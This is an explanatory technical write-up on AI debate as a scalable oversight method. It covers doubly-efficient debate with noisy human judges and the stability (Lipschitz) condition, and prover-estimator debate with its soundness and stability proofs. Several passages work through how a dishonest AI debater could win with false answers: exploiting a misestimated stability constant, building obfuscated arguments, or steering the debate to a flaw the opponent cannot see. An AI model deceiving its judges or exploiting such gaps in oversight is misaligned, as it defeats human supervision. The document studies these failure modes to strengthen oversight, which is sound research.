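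They disagreed about another case. An inventor presents a box that supposedly produces electricity forever and shows the boss that it powers a device. The honest debater knows perpetual motion is impossible, but the boss, who acts as judge, doesn't know the physics. Shah thought doubly-efficient debate would turn this into a question about what the boss would conclude after thinking for a long time. The honest debater could split her case into claims, for example that scientists have tested the conservation of energy many times and that the evidence strongly supports it. The debaters would then pursue one disputed claim and ignore the others.

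bhauth replied that a short argument needs concepts such as entropy, which the boss lacks, and that without them one would have to consider every type of machine separately. Shah answered that the boss doesn't have to understand claims that the debate never reaches. He also didn't expect judges to be unable to grasp a concept given unlimited time and explanation, and he wanted to keep the gap between judge and debaters small by aligning models in stages. bhauth thought that such gaps already exist between people.

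The transcript theorem supports Shah's argument only if the honest debater can write out the boss's whole line of thought, including the lessons in thermodynamics and the record of the experiments. Shah's suggestion of picking one disputed claim and splitting it again would avoid most of that writing, but this is recursive debate, which the theorem doesn't protect from obfuscated arguments. Recursive debate could still work for the conservation of energy if the honest debater knows the evidence well enough to see which of the inventor's claims is false.

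### Errors by the judge

Because the model defines correctness by the oracle's answers, the theorems do not protect against human mistakes. In the slides for their conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as future work the possibility that debaters exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong. In the 2023 paper, they ask whether debate could tolerate an oracle that errs on a limited or randomly chosen set of questions. Even without such errors, two competent lawyers may read the same clause differently, and then neither 0 nor 1 is the correct bit for Alice to write.

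## What does doubly-efficient debate assume when human judgement is noisy?

When lawyers disagree about clause 612, Alice can write the share who would accept it, such as 90%, instead of a 0 or a 1. Theorem 6.2 of the 2023 paper gives a debate protocol in which she states such probabilities. The theorem covers only procedures whose output doesn't depend too strongly on small errors in those probabilities, so the older protocol also has a stability assumption.

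In the 2024 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a noisy judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Developers who train language models on human ratings already treat judgements this way. For each question, the oracle that represents human judgement returns 1 with a fixed probability, and it makes a fresh draw each time.

The procedure M can therefore give different outputs on different runs. The correct answer is "yes" if M outputs 1 more than two thirds of the time, and "no" if it does so less than one third of the time. The theorem applies only if every input fits one of these two cases. Individual people may judge wrongly, as long as M gives the right answer on more than two thirds of runs.

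### How small errors add up

Alice can only estimate what fraction of people would say "yes", and the judge can only check her estimate against a sample. The protocol therefore has to tolerate small errors, and these can add up. Suppose that for each of the contract's 1,024 clauses, M asks a randomly chosen lawyer whether they accept it, and outputs 1 if every answer is yes. If no lawyer would ever object, M always outputs 1. If one lawyer in 1,024 would object to each clause, M outputs 1 only 37% of the time. In general, errors of size 1/T at each of T steps can change the verdict.

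Definition 6.1 limits this effect. Let O be the real oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is *K-Lipschitz at O* if, for every input and every O′,

|P(M outputs 1 using O) − P(M outputs 1 using O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question),

where the difference on a question is the gap between the two oracles' probabilities of returning 1. If K is 2 and every probability is off by at most one percentage point, M's chance of outputting 1 moves by less than two points. Every procedure of T steps satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T, so the condition only says something when K is much smaller than that.

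Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that any practical setup will misestimate these probabilities slightly. If M's result depends on such errors, they think it is hardly meaningful to ask for the result, even with real human data for every question. They compare two statistics about a population's yes-or-no answers. A few wrong answers barely change the mean, but each one flips the XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of people say "yes". If each of 1,024 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering wrongly, the XOR is wrong 44% of the time.

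### The protocol

The debaters build the transcript one bit at a time. In each round:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on. For a mechanical step this is 0 or 1. For a human judgement, it is the fraction of people who would say "yes".
2. A fresh copy of each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, so 0.70 and 0.85 give 0.55.
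3. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most Alice's stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob lets the round stand or stops the debate. If he stops it, the judge collects human answers to that one question and compares the fraction of "yes" answers with Alice's probability. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, Alice wins when the last bit is 1.

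The joint draw prevents Alice from choosing convenient answers. Suppose 90% of lawyers would accept each of 20 clauses. With random draws, all 20 verdicts are "yes" in only 12% of runs. If Alice could pick the verdicts herself, she could correctly report 90% for every clause and still record "yes" each time. Cross-examination prevents either copy from seeing the other's number, so the result is uniformly random as long as one of the numbers is.

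In the caffeine example, M is the researcher's plan for combining the published studies in a meta-analysis. Some steps are mechanical, such as fitting a random-effects model, which pools studies whose true effects may differ. Others require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suppose that Alice gives a probability of 3/4 that a human would find such a flaw in one study, and leaves the study out. Bob thinks the probability is wrong and stops the debate, and human raters then judge whether the study has a clear flaw. If close to three quarters of them see one, Alice wins.

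Bob is disputing Alice's probability, not the decision to leave out the study. If she had correctly stated 1/4, the draw could still have excluded the study, and Bob would have had no grounds to object. Another run of the same debate might include it. This randomness is harmless only if the plan's conclusion is usually the same whichever borderline studies are included.

A probability of 3/4 can also have different causes. A quarter of competent readers may disagree about what counts as a flaw, or most raters may not understand the study and may be guessing. The protocol treats these cases alike. In the 2024 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that later work could separate inherent randomness from the judge's lack of knowledge.

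### Working out K

A judgement is pivotal if changing it alone would change M's output. For a fixed list of independent judgements, M's sensitivity to very small errors is at most the average number of pivotal judgements per run. Larger errors need a separate check.

Suppose a procedure outputs 1 only if all of 100 judgements are "yes". If every judgement is certain to be "yes", changing any one of them would change the output. Lowering each judgement's probability of "yes" from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance of outputting 1 to 90.5%. That 9.5-point fall is 95 times the 0.1-point shift that caused it. The ratio approaches 100 for smaller shifts, so K is about 100.

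In a majority vote of 101 independent judgements, each 90% likely to be "yes", about 91 are "yes" in a typical run, so one changed vote almost never changes the result. Even if every probability falls to 80%, a "yes" majority is still practically certain. The worst case is a fall to about 42%, where the majority is "yes" only 5% of the time. That 48-point fall lowers the chance of a "yes" majority by about 95 points, so K is about 2.

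The low value of K depends on the margin. If the same 101 people are almost evenly split, K rises to about 8. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that holds if most published papers support it. If 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mistaken paper overturns it, but if two thirds support it, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrong to overturn it. Under Definition 6.1, with each paper's verdict otherwise certain, K is 50 in the first case and about 2.8 in the second.

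A conclusion that rests on one judgement has a K of only 1, even though a single mistake reverses it. The condition measures the combined effect of many small errors, whereas the usual check in a meta-analysis is whether dropping one study changes the result. If wrongly excluding any one of 12 studies would flip the caffeine verdict, K would be at least 12.

Rewriting the procedure can lower K. Suppose M asks 101 lawyers about each of 100 clauses, takes the majority answer on each clause, and outputs 1 if every majority accepts. If at least 90% of lawyers agree about each clause, K falls from about 100 to about 3. The procedure now contains 10,100 judgements instead of 100, but the AI debaters predict nearly all of them. Taking a majority doesn't help with a clause on which lawyers are evenly divided.

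### What the judge has to pay

The proof requires M's output probability to change by at most 1/150, so errors in the oracle probabilities must stay below 1/d, where d = 150K rounded up. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the judge must give a number of answers proportional to d², and therefore to K². The paper sets this number at r = 192 · d² · ln 100. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 20 million answers to a single question.

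| Procedure | Judgements in one full run | K | Human answers if Bob stops the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single judgement | 1 | 1 | 20 million |
| Majority of 101, each 90% likely to be "yes" | 101 | about 2 | 80 million |
| 100 clauses, each with a panel of 101 | 10,100 | about 3 | 200 million |
| Majority of 101, almost evenly split | 101 | about 8 | 1.3 billion |
| All of 100 judgements must be "yes" | 100 | about 100 | 200 billion |

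In every row, carrying out the whole procedure once with real people would take far less work. The theorem gives a saving only for very long procedures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge saves time and queries when K grows more slowly than √T, and that the most interesting case is a constant K. K grows slowly enough for a majority vote with a clear margin, but not for one with n nearly even votes, where K is about 0.8√n and K² grows as fast as n. A procedure that requires every judgement to be "yes" does even worse. T also counts mechanical steps, so to save human time, K must be well below the square root of the number of human judgements.

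For the contract with one lawyer per clause, K is 1,024, and a challenge would require about 21 trillion answers about one clause. Reading the whole contract takes only 1,024 answers. The deterministic protocol settled the same dispute with one query because it assumed that every lawyer gives the same answer.

The constants are larger than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same precision with a sixth as many answers, or 3.3 million for K = 1. A finite pool of raters could reduce the number of answers needed much further. If the oracle stands for a random member of a panel of 500 people who never change their answers, the judge can ask all 500 and learn the probability exactly.

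Precision is the harder requirement to relax. The judge accepts Alice's probability only if it differs from the observed fraction by less than 1/(4d), which is 1/600 for K = 1. In the caffeine debate, "close to three quarters" would then mean between 74.83% and 75.17%. The honest debaters must predict human answers even more precisely. In the proof, they do this by sampling their own predictions, about 50 million times per step when T is 1,000 and K is 1. This assumes that the predictions have the same distribution as real answers. With real models, a small systematic bias would remain no matter how many samples they drew.

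### The computer-checked version

The theorem also has a proof in Lean 4, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Irving (2023) announced the proof in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* and described the theorem as fairly simple. The constants in the Lean proof differ from those in the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones.

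According to DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* (2023), the computer-checked result concerns correctness. It measures time only by the number of oracle queries and leaves out memory. It also requires the Lipschitz bound in fewer cases than the paper does, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. A trusted part of the protocol draws each random bit, so the computer-checked proof does not cover the argument that neither debater can steer the joint draw.

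### Why a violation endangers safety

Theorem 6.2 guarantees that honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the answer is "yes", and that dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is "no". The majority result of about 130 repeated debates is right 99% of the time. The proofs of both guarantees use the Lipschitz condition.

To prove completeness, suppose the true answer is "yes", so M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3. Honest Alice's probabilities are all within 1/(8d) of the true values with probability at least 49/50. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit behaves as if M had run with an oracle that gives Alice's probabilities. That oracle differs from the real one by less than 1/d, so the Lipschitz condition limits the loss to 1/150. If Bob does stop the debate, the judge's sample supports Alice with probability above 49/50. Her chance of winning is therefore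 at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.634.

Soundness concerns a dishonest Alice when M outputs 1 with probability below 1/3. Bob makes his own estimate at every step and stops the debate if it differs from hers by at least 1/(2d). If she misstates a probability by 3/(4d) or more, Bob almost always notices and the judge almost always agrees with him. Smaller lies may pass, and Alice can tell one at every step, but the proof uses the Lipschitz condition to show that these smaller lies together gain her at most 1/150. Allowances of 1/25 and 1/50 cover cases where Bob or the judge draws a misleading sample, and 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 is exactly 2/5.

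Suppose the designers wrongly assume K = 1 for the contract with one lawyer per clause, and that 99.85% of lawyers would accept each clause. All 1,024 lawyers accept in only 21.5% of runs, so the correct answer is "no". Alice states 100% for every clause, which is off by 0.15 percentage points and within the judge's tolerance of about 0.17. If Bob stops the debate, the judge accepts her probability. If he doesn't, every verdict comes out as "yes". Alice wins almost every time with a false answer, even though Bob knows that she has misstated every probability.

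The same mistake can hurt an honest Alice. If 99.99% of lawyers accept each clause, M outputs 1 in 90% of runs and the answer is "yes". If an AI system instead predicts 99.91%, it is within the allowed error at each step, but the last bit is 1 only 40% of the time.

Designers can avoid both failures by setting K to the total number of judgements, but then a challenge takes more work than running M with real people. To save work, they must know that a smaller K is valid. This is harder to establish when Alice supplies the plan, as in the witness version of the theorem (Theorem 7.2). That version assumes that the checking procedure satisfies the Lipschitz condition whatever plan she offers, so the procedure has to reject fragile plans before the debaters carry them out.

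Prover-estimator debate also has a stability condition, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues need it "only for usefulness, not safety". An honest prover may lose if her argument is unstable, but an honest estimator can still beat a false argument.

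## How does prover-estimator debate beat an argument whose flaw nobody can find?

In ordinary recursive debate, Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he has to name a false subclaim and can't find one. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to point out where his probabilities are wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, she can't do this reliably, so she gains almost nothing by lying.

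Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the protocol its current form in July 2026, when they corrected an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version.

### The rules, round by round

In the pull-request example, Alice claims that her new code works. Before the debate, the parties agree on a combining rule, which turns the answers to q subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. Suppose the rule is that the code counts as working if at least two of three independent test suites show that it does, so q is 3. The parties also fix d, the number of levels of splitting, and ρ, which limits how fragile an honest argument may be. Both are 2 here.

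1. Alice answers the question with "yes" or "no".
2. Bob states the probability that the true answer is "yes". The protocol draws a "yes" or "no" with that probability, and Alice receives 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
4. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
5. Bob gives a probability for each of the 2^q possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
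6. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's distribution, and the combining rule turns it into a 1 or a 0 for the current claim.
7. If Alice said "too low", her reward is the stake times the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and "about right" earns zero. Bob loses whatever she gains.
8. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's probability for it carries over, and the debate returns to step 3.

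After d splits, Alice makes one last call and a human judges the remaining claim. The human's answer replaces the drawn result. The stake is 1/ρᵈ in the first round and grows by a factor of ρ each round until it reaches 1 for the human check. In the example, the opening reward is 1/8 and the later stakes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

Suppose Bob puts the chance that the code works at 60%. Alice's opening reward is then 0.075 on average. She says that 60% is too low and offers the three test suites as subclaims. Bob treats them as independent and gives each an 80% chance of showing that the code works, which implies an 89.6% chance that at least two of them do. This contradicts his 60% estimate, and since Alice predicted the direction of the discrepancy, she gains another 0.074 on average. She then picks the suite that tests calls to an outside library, and Bob's 80% estimate for it goes into the next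 round. Two rounds later, the remaining claim might be that one test run used the library version installed in production. If Bob gives this claim 80%, Alice says that is too low, and a person looks up the version and confirms the claim, she gains 0.2.

Alice has to say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low before the result is drawn. Otherwise she could always be right, because the result is 0 or 1 and Bob's probability lies somewhere between.

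Bob has to state a whole distribution because the suites' separate probabilities don't determine how likely it is that at least two of the three succeed. If each suite has an 80% chance of success, that probability is 89.6% when they are independent and 80% when they always succeed or fail together. Other patterns of dependence can produce anything from 70% to 100%.

The final claims are about small pieces of a complete proof that nobody has written out. When the debate reaches a piece, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate writes it, as in cross-examination, and the human judges what it wrote.

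### One bug in ten blocks

As an example of obfuscation, Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the person who wrote it may not know where they are. Suppose there is exactly one bug. An overall test fails, so both debaters know that the function is broken, but neither knows where the bug is. Alice still claims that the function works. She divides it into ten blocks and asserts that each is correct, and the combining rule requires all ten to be correct.

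Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0. For the blocks, he spreads his probability evenly over ten combinations, each with exactly one faulty block. He therefore gives each block a 90% chance of being correct, which is off by 1/10 for the nine good ones. The whole function fails in all ten combinations, which agrees with his probability of 0 for the claim, so Alice earns nothing in this round whatever she calls.

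If Bob had instead treated the blocks as independent, each with a 90% chance of being correct, all ten would be correct 35% of the time. Alice could then have said that 0 was too low and collected 35% of the stake on average.

Alice now picks a block. Bob's 90% is ten points too low if the block is correct and ninety points too high if it contains the bug. If a human judged the block at this point, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten by calling "too low" and lose 0.9 the tenth time, an average of zero. Calling "too high" would also average zero.

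She splits the block into ten lines instead. Bob gives a 90% chance that all ten are correct, and a 1% chance to each of the ten cases in which one particular line is wrong. This agrees with his earlier 90%, so Alice again earns nothing. Each line has a 99% chance of being correct, so on a correct line Bob is off by only 0.01. Alice picks a line, says that 99% is too low, and a person checks it. She earns 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Under the older rules, if Bob could only pick lines at random, she would have won those 99 debates outright.

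An honest Alice with a suitable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, which is 1/8 with the values used above. The ten-block argument is not suitable, even when it is true. If the function had no bug, a dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities, and Alice would earn only 0.01. The protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones, so it rejects both. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument.

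In the discussion of the 2025 post, the user Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example, she could steer the debate to the faulty line, say that 99% is too high, and earn 0.99 while defending a false answer. Irving replied that the paper gives both debaters access to the same heuristics, as would be the case if they were copies of one model. He expected a much stronger or very different Alice to find arguments that Bob could not defend against.

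### Probabilities that Alice cannot improve on

Bob's strategy uses a mathematical idea from research on prediction algorithms. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked what it means for an algorithm to give a patient a 50% chance of surviving five years, since each patient either survives or doesn't. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. A prediction of 50% is then wrong for every patient, but nobody with limited computing power can do better.

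To make this precise, they imagine a medical board that examines patients' files. Some files record what really happened, while others record an outcome drawn at random from the algorithm's predictions. The predictions are *outcome indistinguishable*, for a given set of tests and a tolerance ε, if every test in the set satisfies

|P(test accepts a file with the real outcome) − P(test accepts a file with a drawn outcome)| ≤ ε.

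In a debate, the patients become claims, and the outcomes become combinations of true and false subclaims. The tests are small programs that may call Alice's strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let a test return any number from −1 to 1, instead of only "accept" or "reject", so that Alice's reward can serve as a test. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if every test has nearly the same average on answers drawn from his distribution as on the correct answers.

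The predictor's required size depends on what information the tests can use. Dwork and colleagues proved that if a test of size s uses only the file, the outcome and the prediction for that patient, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² is enough, however complicated the real process is. If tests can also query the predictor about other patients, the predictor may have to be far larger. Under plausible complexity assumptions, its size can't stay polynomial in both s and 1/ε. Alice's rewards depend only on Bob's probabilities for claims that come up in the debate, so the first kind of test is enough and Bob can stay fairly small.

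### The soundness theorem

Fix any strategy for Alice, honest or not. Theorem 6.1 of the 2026 paper guarantees that some Bob of limited size holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error margin that can be as small as one likes, provided Bob is large enough. With ρ and d both equal to 2, an Alice who answers 70% of questions correctly averages at most 0.0875 + η, and one who always lies averages at most η.

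The proof begins with the opening reward, which Alice receives when a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. By indistinguishability, the true answer would match hers about as often, so she receives the reward about as often as she is right. This gives the first term of the bound.

In each later round, Alice's reward depends on a draw from Bob's new distribution. If the drawn answers were replaced with the true ones, her average reward would change by less than some small δ, because Bob's distribution is indistinguishable from the truth. With true answers to the subclaims, the combining rule returns the true answer to the current claim, so the reward compares the truth with Bob's earlier probability for that claim. To gain from this comparison, Alice must have picked a claim on which Bob was wrong and predicted the direction of his error. If she could do this reliably, her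 choice and prediction would together form a test that distinguishes Bob's earlier distribution from the truth. But that distribution is also indistinguishable from the truth, so her average gain from the comparison is below δ.

Each round therefore earns her less than 2δ on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add up these gains over the rounds and set δ to η/(2d + 1) to get the bound.

This argument does not require stability. The bound holds even if a dishonest Alice splits her claim so that a single error overturns it, or splits it into subclaims that no available strategy can answer.

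The proof requires the combining rule to give the right answer whenever it receives the right answers to the subclaims. Li and colleagues state this condition explicitly for the same class of problems. The rule may reject a proposed split, and people should be able to verify easily that the splits it accepts are valid. If "the code works" means that it works in production, and two test suites can pass while it fails there, the theorem gives no protection.

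Biased human judges can cause similar trouble. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the 2025 post, imagined judges who find any negatively worded claim improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make the human answers contradict one another. Bob would then lose either by disagreeing with the judge or by contradicting himself. Irving accepted that this is a big issue. He described debate as a faster way to evaluate a large computation that one could otherwise carry out branch by branch, so debate doesn't help if human bias makes the full computation unsafe.

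### How the proof constructs Bob

To show that suitable probabilities exist, the proof constructs them with *online gradient descent*, a method that makes many small corrections, each in response to the latest error.

1. Start with a Bob who considers all 2^q combinations equally likely.
2. Look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, whose average differs by at least δ between Bob's distribution and the truth.
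3. If there is one, shift Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, and adjust them so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
4. Repeat until no such test remains.

In the ten-block example, Bob starts by giving each block a 50% chance of being correct. One test checks whether the block that Alice picks is correct. This happens 90% of the time under the true answers but 50% of the time under Bob's distribution, so the correction makes combinations in which that block is correct more likely. If Alice can recognize certain blocks that are correct 99% of the time, a test that uses this ability will show that Bob's 90% for those blocks is too low. Further corrections will raise it toward 99%, so Bob's probabilities end up reflecting whatever Alice's strategy can detect.

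A standard theorem about online gradient descent limits the number of corrections. As long as some test still shows a difference of δ, the average difference over all the steps so far is at least δ. But the theorem bounds this average by a constant times √(2^q/T) after T steps, so the corrections must end after on the order of 2^q/δ² steps. For three subclaims and a δ of 0.01, that is about 80,000 steps, ignoring constant factors.

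The finished Bob is a record of these corrections. Given a new claim, he starts from equal probabilities and applies the corrections in order, calling Alice's strategy to compute each one. He can do this without knowing the true answers, but choosing the corrections requires those answers, which could take exponential time to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that their algorithm "cannot be run". It proves that a small Bob exists but gives no practical way to find one. Whether training could find one is a separate question.

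### How large Bob has to be

By the theorem, a circuit whose size is on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

is large enough for Bob, where n is the length of the question and each gate may call Alice's strategy once. The width q matters most:

| Subclaims per split (q) | Combinations (2^q) | Factor q · 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 163,840 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10.7 billion |

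The factor 2^q enters the proof three times, through the number of corrections, the number of probabilities each correction changes, and the computation needed to write out the whole distribution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require q to stay constant as the question gets longer. This restriction is awkward because arguments that can survive a few mistakes often rest on many pieces of evidence. For a single majority vote over 99 papers, the factor would be about 10⁹¹.

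A better proof might lower the exponent. The complexity of a later algorithm by Dwork and others grows only in proportion to 2^q, but it adds a factor about as large as the number of weights in the debaters' neural network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their own. Removing the exponential growth looks harder. *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (Chen, Chung and Liao, 2018) studies a closely related problem in cryptography, where a simulator must produce a short string of ℓ bits that a family of tests can't distinguish from the real one. It proves that if the simulator uses the tests only as black boxes and meets one further mild restriction, it must be more complex than the tests by a factor of at least the order of 2^ℓ/ε². The ℓ bits correspond to the q truth values in a debate.

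The error margin η also increases the size. An honest Alice may earn as little as 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so η must be smaller than that for the bound to distinguish her from a liar. If η is a tenth of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in the small example with q = 3, the formula gives about 39 million times n for an argument with only nine final claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect debate to take less work than checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than q. But 1/η² grows like ρ²ᵈ and the number of final claims is qᵈ, so the formula can grow more slowly than the argument only if ρ is below the square root of q. For q = 10 and ρ = 2, a whole debate's total falls below the number of final claims only after about 45 levels of splitting, even without counting n and the constant factors.

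These figures are upper limits that cover every possible Alice, and a much simpler Bob may be enough against a particular Alice. Bob needed only a little arithmetic against the ten-block argument. The figures also measure computing power, not human time, since the human still judges only one claim per debate.

### A different Bob for each Alice

In the theorem, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. If she changes hers, the same Bob may start losing. Suppose Alice learns that half of all bugs are in the block that handles errors. She can pick that block and say that Bob's 90% estimate is too high. If a human judged the block directly, she would earn 0.4 on average. Another Bob, who gives that block a 50% chance of being correct, would stop her, and the theorem guarantees that a suitable Bob exists for her new strategy. But it doesn't guarantee that a single Bob of limited size can beat every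 Alice.

Game theorists call this order of play a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. Theorem 6.2 applies when Alice is the leader. It assumes that, on all but a small fraction of questions, Alice has a strategy available that can answer every subclaim, and the decomposition is stable. In every approximate equilibrium, she then correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions, where ε sets how small the fraction of exceptions and the error margin must be. Li and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the prover-estimator paper, call this a much weaker guarantee than one in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. They also expect it to make training less stable.

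Developers could in principle use Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked, because it falls below a known threshold if she often lies. This check is reliable only if Bob plays close to his best response, because a dishonest Alice can get as high a payoff as an honest one against a weak Bob.

The guarantee is also an average over the distribution of questions. Bob can be badly wrong on a particular question, as he was when he gave the faulty line a 99% chance of being correct. Rare lies are hard to discourage for the same reason. If ρ and d are both 2, lying on one question in a thousand lowers the bound on Alice's payoff by only 0.000125. The theorem shows that such lies reduce her payoff only if the error margin η is smaller than this, which makes the factor 1/η² in Bob's size greater than 64 million.

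## What is the stability assumption, and why does the honest prover need it?

The soundness theorem limits what a lying Alice can earn. Training favors honesty only if an honest Alice can reliably earn more than that limit, even when Bob lies. Bob may have unlimited computing power, and he wants her correct argument to look worthless.

### A lie that shrinks at every split

Suppose the function with ten blocks has no bug, but Bob answers as he would if it had one. He gives the whole function a probability of 0 and each block 90%. Every combination he allows contains a faulty block, so the drawn result agrees with his 0, and he has reduced an error of 100 points to ten points on each block without penalty. Splitting the blocks into lines reduces the error to one point, so Alice earns only 0.01 when a person checks a line.

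With q subclaims per split and d splits, this attack leaves her with 1/qᵈ, which is no better than the old protocol, in which Bob guesses where the flaw is.

How well the attack works depends on the combining rule. In the pull request example with three test suites, ρ and d are both 2, and an honest Alice should earn at least 1/8. Suppose first that all three suites must succeed, and that the next split also has three subclaims that must all be true. Bob again starts at 0. He then lets exactly one suite fail in each combination, so each suite is off by 1/3. After the second split, each subclaim is off by 1/9. Alice earns 0.111 from the human check, less than 1/8.

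Now suppose that the result passes if any two of the three suites pass. To make it fail every time, Bob needs two failing suites in every combination, so he has to put each suite at 1/3, which is off by 2/3. After the second split the squared errors are still 4/9, and Alice earns 0.444. The evidence is the same in both cases, but under the second rule Bob can't support a large lie with only small errors.

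### The definition

Stability measures how much of a lie small errors can support. Definition 5.3 in the July 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues starts from the correct answers to the subclaims and considers every way in which Bob might distribute his probability over the 2^q combinations. A split is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε above 0 and every such distribution,

if P(subclaim i is wrong) ≤ ε for each i, then P(combined result is wrong) ≤ ρ · ε.

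The condition must hold at every split the debate might reach when Alice uses her strategy. Bob's probabilities influence which subclaim she picks, so she can't include a fragile split and rely on the debate never reaching it.

The ε in the definition limits each subclaim's *marginal* probability of being wrong, which is its overall chance of being wrong, whatever happens to the others. (The 2025 version of the paper used conditional probabilities instead, which caused the error in its main theorem.) The definition doesn't limit how errors occur together, so Bob can correlate them. If each of three suites has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, at least two are wrong only 2.8% of the time. But Bob can make errors occur only in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs occurring 5% of the time. Each suite is still wrong 10% of the time, but the result is now wrong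 15% of the time. This is the worst he can do, so ρ for the two-out-of-three rule is 1.5.

In general, 1/ρ is the smallest error per subclaim that lets Bob support a complete lie. It is 1/10 for the ten blocks and 2/3 for the two-out-of-three rule.

### Why lying never pays Bob

The protocol raises the stakes by a factor of ρ each round. If the argument is ρ-stable, this increase is just enough to cancel what Bob gains by shrinking his error.

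Honest Alice answers the question correctly and splits each claim in a stable way. She says "too low" when the current claim is true and "too high" when it is false. After each split, she picks the subclaim for which Bob's marginal probability is furthest from the truth. To do this, she has to know the correct answer to every subclaim, an assumption called A-provability.

Let e₀ be Bob's error on the main claim, e₁ his largest error on a subclaim after the first split, and so on up to e_d after the last split. Alice's average earnings then have the following parts:

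- **The opening draw** matches her answer with probability 1 − e₀, so she earns (1 − e₀)/ρᵈ⁺¹.
- **Split number j** earns her at least (eⱼ₋₁ − ρeⱼ)/ρᵈ⁺¹⁻ʲ. Suppose the current claim is true. Bob's earlier probability for it was 1 − eⱼ₋₁. By stability, his new distribution makes the result come out wrong with probability at most ρeⱼ, so the result averages at least 1 − ρeⱼ. Alice said "too low" and collects the difference, multiplied by the stake. The same calculation works for a false claim with the signs reversed.
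- **The human check** has a stake of 1 and earns her e_d.

For d = 2, the total is at least

(1 − e₀)/ρ³ + (e₀ − ρe₁)/ρ² + (e₁ − ρe₂)/ρ + e₂.

The two terms with e₁ cancel, and so do the two with e₂. The same happens at every intermediate level when d is larger, which leaves

[1 + (ρ − 1)e₀] / ρᵈ⁺¹.

Since ρ is at least 1, this is never less than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is exactly what Alice earns if Bob is honest throughout. Bob pays whatever she earns after the opening draw, so he can't do better than tell the truth. (The sum printed in the paper counts Bob's loss at the human check as a gain and assigns it to the wrong level. With those slips corrected, the terms cancel as above, and the paper's final result is right.)

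In the pull-request example with the two-out-of-three rule, an honest Bob gives the working code 100% and Alice earns 0.125. If he instead says 0% and then tells the truth about the suites, Alice earns nothing from the opening draw but 0.25 from the first split.

Alice can lose money along the way. Suppose Bob honestly starts at 100% and then puts each suite at 1/3, so the result always fails. Alice said "too low", so she loses 0.25. But Bob is now committed to 1/3 for a suite that actually succeeds, and the next stake is twice as large. If he returns to the truth, she gains 0.333 and finishes with 0.208. If he keeps lying, the human check eventually exposes the remaining error at the highest stake.

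The stakes can't grow more slowly than ρ. Otherwise Bob could introduce errors at a fragile split, gain what Alice loses, and later correct the errors while losing less than he gained. But the last stake is fixed at 1, so every increase makes the first rewards smaller. This is why the guaranteed payoff falls to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

The guarantee holds on each question that meets the assumptions, averaged only over the protocol's random draws. In this respect it is stronger than the soundness theorem, which averages over questions and needs a Bob tailored to Alice. Theorem 6.1 allows stability and A-provability each to fail on a fraction γ of questions, so the guarantee may fail on at most a fraction 2γ of them.

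### Fractional block sensitivity

The number ρ was already known in *query complexity*, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read to determine a function's value. A *sensitive block* is a set of input bits that changes the function's value when all are flipped. Under the two-out-of-three rule, if all three suites succeed, any two of them form a sensitive block.

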